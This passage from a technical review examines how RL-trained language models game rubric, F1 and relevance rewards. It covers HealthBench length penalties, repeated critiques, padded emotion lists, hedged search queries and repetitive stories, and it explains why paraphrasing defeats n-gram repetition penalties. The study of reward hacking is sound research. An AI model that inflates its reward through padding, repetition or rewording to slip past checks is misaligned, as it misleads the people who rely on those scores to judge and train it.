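Length is measured in characters. The penalty *c* is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its most difficult subset, HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. OpenAI estimated these values by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. The adjustment considerably changes the ranking of OpenAI's models on HealthBench.

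| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. The adjustment, like AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, removes credit for useful detail as well as padding, so the change in rank doesn't show that GPT-5.1's extra text was padding.

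The adjustment also gives a bonus to answers shorter than 2,000 characters. If the formula has no lower limit, an empty answer would gain almost 16 points on HealthBench Hard, half of GPT-5.5's adjusted score of 31.5. The null models on AlpacaEval benefited from a similar bonus.

Longer answers have also scored higher on other benchmarks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The detailed answers were three to four times as long as the concise ones, and both models' scores rose with length. The benchmark now includes length-adjusted scores, but only as a secondary check, because the adjustment is based on two models and may not suit the other eight. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, uses the length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional.

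*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence that these judges reward coverage more than length. Among answers to the same question, all six judges tended to score longer ones higher, with median rank correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But the advantage disappeared when the study compared whole sets of answers. Three sets from one model averaged about 230 characters per answer and scored 0.875 on average, while three from another averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.868. The paper's explanation is that the answer that meets more of a question's criteria is usually also longer.

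This comparison involves only two models, and the one with shorter answers may have been the better model, which could hide a modest preference for length. Still, the result fits how rubrics work, since extra words raise a score only if they cover more criteria.

A policy trained with the rubric as its reward can do this extensively. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with two kinds of reward. One added up a judge's separate marks for each criterion, and the other used a single overall rating that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. The table shows the scores after 200 training steps.

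| Reward | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria marked separately | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall rating | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

Scoring each criterion separately produced higher raw scores than using one overall rating, but the answers were about twice as long, and the length-adjusted score on HealthBench Hard fell almost to zero. If the adjustment used OpenAI's penalty, those answers averaged nearly 8,700 characters, compared with about 4,400 under the overall rating. In training, the model learned to meet 89.6% of the positive criteria with separate scoring and 72.9% with the overall rating. Heo and colleagues suggest that an overall rating stops rising once further points no longer change the judge's impression, while a sum keeps rising with each one. They chose the overall rating for their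 final model.

Rubric rewards don't always have this effect. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on such a reward shortened the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and training on criteria written by people shortened it to 425. The two studies used different models and rubrics, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The starting length may have mattered if much of the text in the original answers met no criterion.

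Developers have also begun to tune their systems for the length-adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models whose developers added instructions about length after studying the penalty on HealthBench Professional. The system's average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. In their data, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, because they left out points that the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68 and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71, so most of the extra length added very little to the score.

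## Repetition and filler learned during training

In most of the tests so far, a researcher wrote the padding or asked a model to write it. Padding can also appear during training without anyone designing it, as it did when Zhao and colleagues' policy stopped answering and replied with stock openers. In 2026, four research teams reported less extreme cases, in which policies repeated criticisms, listed surplus emotion words, added alternatives to search queries or reused phrases in stories. In the first three cases, the policies were rewarded for matching something desirable, and extra text could increase the matches with little or no penalty.

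### Critiques that repeated the same point

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models as pairwise judges, which read two answers, wrote a short critique and chose the better answer.

Developers usually reward such a model only for choosing the answer that people preferred, which is called the outcome reward. With only two options, a model can easily be right by luck or for a bad reason. In the researchers' tests, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of those made by a judge with 7 billion parameters.

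They therefore added a process reward for the critique itself. GPT-5 mini compared each critique with one written by a person and counted the key arguments that matched. The policy received:

- −1 if its output had the wrong format
- 0 if it chose the wrong answer
- 1 + λ × (process reward) if it chose the right one

The process reward is 1 if the critique's F1 score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. F1 combines precision (the share of the policy's arguments that match a human one) with recall (the share of the human arguments that the policy found). The weight λ is at most 1.

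An early version used recall alone, and the policy learned to write far too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Recall had looked like the best measure before training, when Gemini 2.5 Pro used it to classify 49 critiques and matched the researchers' labels on 46. But that test used existing critiques, so it couldn't show what a policy would write once it was trained on the measure.

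F1 worked better until the researchers trained for longer. In the later stages, the policy repeated identical critiques and its outputs became extremely long. The process reward rose implausibly while the outcome reward fell.

The outcome reward could fall while the total reward rose, even though wrong choices earned nothing. Suppose λ is 1 and a policy chooses correctly 70% of the time, earning the process reward in half of those cases. Its average reward is 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.05. If repetition lets it earn the process reward in 90% of correct cases but accuracy drops to 65%, the average rises to 0.65 × 1.9 ≈ 1.24.

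To stop this, Wang and colleagues changed GPT-5 mini's instructions so that it first checks whether the critique makes the same point several times and, if so, scores it zero. They give no figures for how common the repetition was or how much the new instruction reduced it. Their main training runs lasted 1,200 steps, up from 150 in the first experiments, and they describe long training as stable. But they credit the stability to the rule that wrong choices earn nothing, so the effect of the repetition check alone is unknown.

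The check also applied directly to only the 36,255 of 164,062 training pairs that had human critiques. For the rest, a separate reward model trained on examples with human critiques predicted the reward, so it would penalise repetition only as far as it had learned to. The researchers kept updating this reward model during training, because a frozen version became less accurate as the policy's critiques changed.

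Rewarding only the outcome led to a different kind of padding. Critiques from a model trained this way contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, versus 4,436 for the full method. They relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the full method produced more words like "incorrect" and "unusable". The outcome reward didn't depend on the critique, so the model wasn't penalized for stock phrases. These counts cover all the critiques together, so they don't show whether any single critique repeats itself.

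### How copies could raise an F1 score

Repeating a point should not raise an F1 score if the grader counts correctly. Suppose a person's critique makes three key points and the policy's critique makes two, one of which matches. The policy then states the matching point two more times.

| How the grader counts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repetition | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0 |
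| Copies merged into one point | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Copies counted as new points that don't match | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Every copy counted as a match | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 | 1 |

Repetition raises the score only if the grader counts the same match several times. The published instructions, which include the repetition check, tell GPT-5 mini to count only unique arguments. If the earlier instructions did too, GPT-5 mini was probably making mistakes on long, repetitive critiques, though errors by the separate reward model could also be the cause. Wang and colleagues don't say which was the cause.

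### Lists of emotion words

A reward can encourage surplus words even when no model computes the score. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video. The model could use any words, and a formula scored its list by comparing it with one from human annotators.

The formula first merges synonyms, such as "happy" and "joyful". It then groups related emotions using five emotion wheels, diagrams that sort emotions into families. Finally, it removes duplicates and averages the F1 scores from the five wheels.

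The trained model produced long lists with many redundant words. The researchers explain that synonyms don't affect the score, while more words give the model more chances to match the annotators.

The formula for F1 shows when another guess is worthwhile. If *m* of the model's *n* emotions match, and the annotators listed *k*, then

F1 = 2*m*/(*n* + *k*)

Adding an emotion that has probability *q* of matching changes the expected score to 2(*m* + *q*)/(*n* + *k* + 1). The score rises if *q* is greater than *m*/(*n* + *k*), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.68, roughly what the trained model achieved, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than about a one-in-three chance of being right. With recall alone, any guess with some chance of matching would raise the expected score, which is why Wang and colleagues' early reward produced so many criticisms.

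By contrast, adding a synonym doesn't change the score if it is merged with a word already listed. If the annotators wrote "happy, surprised", then "happy" and "happy, joyful, cheerful" both score 0.67. The model may have listed near-synonyms because the wheels group words differently, so an extra word could still match on one of them.

To discourage long lists, Lian and colleagues tested three penalties that multiply the reward by a factor below 1 when the model lists more words than the annotators did. The table shows the factors for a clip where the annotators listed three emotions. The last column gives the score out of 100 on 532 test clips.

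| Penalty | Factor for *n* words against *k* | 6 words | 12 words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| Logarithmic | ln *k* / ln *n* | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 |
| Proportional | *k*/*n* | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| Strict | 1/(*n* − *k* + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the test score by less than a point. Their averages over three runs were 68.00, 68.05 and 67.74, respectively, which are too close to rank them with confidence. The researchers advise against the strict penalty because it made the reward deteriorate during training. Under the logarithmic penalty, when the annotators listed only one emotion, any longer list gets no reward because ln *k* is zero.

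The small loss suggests that most of the extra words were padding. But the test uses the same formula as the reward, so removing synonyms doesn't raise the score, even though doing so makes the list shorter and easier to read.

### Search queries with several meanings

In *CoRe* (2026), Wen and colleagues at TikTok describe a policy that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform. (It is unrelated to the Core filter for factuality scores.) The policy uses the last video a person watched to make their next query more specific. Its reward comes from the platform's relevance model, which scores how well a query fits a video. The reward is high if the rewritten query scores higher with videos that people clicked than with videos they ignored.

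During a pilot, the policy began to add clauses that covered several possible meanings. In an invented example, someone watches a video about bread and then searches for "starter". A useful rewrite of the query would be "how to feed a sourdough starter", while a hedged one might be "how to feed a sourdough starter or buy a starter kit or easy starter recipes".

Wen and colleagues found two reasons why hedging paid off:

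- The relevance model slightly favoured queries that shared words with a video. Clicked videos tended to cover more meanings than ignored ones, so extra keywords raised their scores more.
- The system cut off queries at 30 tokens before scoring them, so a query that ran past the limit lost nothing for its extra length.

The problem did not show in the reward, which kept improving. The team noticed it because they also tracked average query length and the share of queries that reached the limit, and both were rising from week to week.

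The fix is a penalty that multiplies the reward by (25/*L*)^0.05 if the query's length, *L*, is above 25 tokens, and by a further 0.98 if the query was cut off. A query that reaches the limit therefore keeps 0.991 × 0.98 = 97% of its reward. To test the penalty, the team trained two models on the same week of data, one with it and one without.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
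| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Queries that reached the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

A 3% penalty had a surprisingly large effect. One likely reason is that the policy learned from comparisons between the two best and two worst of 30 rewrites, so a small penalty could change which rewrites were compared.

The full reward rose by about 1.3%, but it includes the penalty, and having fewer queries at the limit would by itself account for the whole increase. The increase therefore does not show that the shorter queries were better. They did no worse, though, which suggests that the hedging had added little beyond length. This is a single comparison on one week of data.

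The team now checks four measures of the policy's writing, including length, before each weekly update. In five months, it rejected three of 20 updates because of these measures and one because the reward had fallen.

### Repetition in stories graded with a rubric

For open-ended writing, a judge often has to grade the whole text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a rubric to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write stories.

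In the standard method, the judge graded each story alone against the whole rubric. In the new method, a frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories from a set of eight written for the same prompt, one criterion at a time. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps until there were 13, and the newest always received half the weight.

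The researchers measured how often the stories reused the same word sequences, where a lower score means less repetition.

| Model | Repetition score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 |
| Standard rubric reward | 13.58 |
| Pairwise reward with criteria added gradually | 7.52 |

The standard reward increased repetition by 18%, and the new one reduced it by 35%. Under the standard method, the training reward climbed almost to the maximum, but the stories did not steadily win more comparisons against those of the untrained model. Some of the trained model's stories also contained stray symbols in the middle of a sentence.

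Motwani and colleagues treat the repetition as a sign that the policy was exploiting a judge that overlooks redundancy, but they did not test whether the judge gave repetitive stories higher scores. The repetition could instead be a side effect of the policy losing variety, since a policy that comes to favour a few phrases will repeat them even if repetition doesn't affect its score. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices of the next word, fell to 73% of its starting value under the standard reward but only to 93% under the new one.

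The new method changed both the judging and the schedule of criteria, and the study gives no repetition scores for either change alone. It does give win rates against the untrained model on one story benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| Reward | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Each story graded alone | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Stories compared in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

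Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the improvement here. Adding criteria gradually may matter more for variety, because without it entropy fell to 83% of its starting value within 300 steps. The researchers chose to add criteria gradually because when they trained on a single criterion, scores on it kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

A pairwise reward can't approach a ceiling, because the average story always wins half its comparisons. But this doesn't correct a judge's bias. If the judge prefers repetitive stories, those stories will win more comparisons, and the policy will learn to repeat itself.

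### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, not just the final answer. Whether repetition raises the overall score depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Suppose a solution has three good steps, each scored 0.9, and one bad step scored 0.3. The policy restates good steps four times, and the reward model gives each restatement 0.9.

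| Way of combining the scores | Original | With four repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Lowest score | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Adding up the step scores rewards every repeated step, just as some factuality scores reward every repeated claim. Averaging them still rewards copies if they score better than the rest of the solution. Using only the lowest step score doesn't reward copies, but it ignores improvements to any step except the worst. Another option is to score the solution so far after each step and reward only the change in score, so a copy that leaves the score unchanged earns nothing.

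As with factuality scores, repetition can raise the reward even if the model scores every step correctly. The same is true when the reward is given directly for longer reasoning. If a policy repeats itself to collect such a reward, the result shows a weakness in that reward, but doesn't show whether a judge would have preferred the longer text.

### Penalties for repeated wording

A developer can also search the text for repetition and subtract a penalty from the reward. An n-gram penalty is based on the share of sequences of *n* consecutive words that appeared earlier in the text. A repeated-substring check finds the longest passage that occurs more than once and flags the text if that passage exceeds a set length.

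The table shows both for three short critiques, using three-word sequences and ignoring capitals and punctuation. Each critique has 12 words and therefore ten such sequences.

| Critique | Repeated three-word sequences | Longest repeated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer B gets the date wrong. | 4 of 10 | 6 words |
| Answer B gets the date wrong. The second reply misdates the event. | 0 of 10 | 1 word |
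| Answer B gets the date wrong. Answer B gets the place wrong. | 2 of 10 | 4 words |

If the penalty is half the repeated share, the exact copy loses 0.2 points and the paraphrase loses nothing, although neither adds information. The last critique loses 0.1 points even though its second sentence reports a new error. A substring check for repeated passages of five words or more would flag the exact copy and not the last critique, but like the penalty, it would miss the paraphrase.

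Paraphrasing defeats both methods, and a policy can learn to paraphrase during training. If repetition raises its reward and only exact copies are penalized, the policy earns more reward by rewording the copies. Reworded repetition could also be harder for a judge to notice. The repeated lists that Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred in 2023 were reworded, so neither method would have reliably caught them.

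The repetition score for stories has the same limitation, since it also counts repeated word sequences. The drop to 7.52 shows that the stories reused less wording, but they could still have described the same event or feeling several times in different words. Some repeated wording in fiction, such as a refrain, is also deliberate.

Catching paraphrases requires comparing meaning. Wang and colleagues do this in principle by instructing GPT-5 mini to look for repeated points rather than repeated words. But their method relies on a language model to notice the repetition, and a critique that restates one point in its closing sentence gets the same zero as one that repeats itself for pages.
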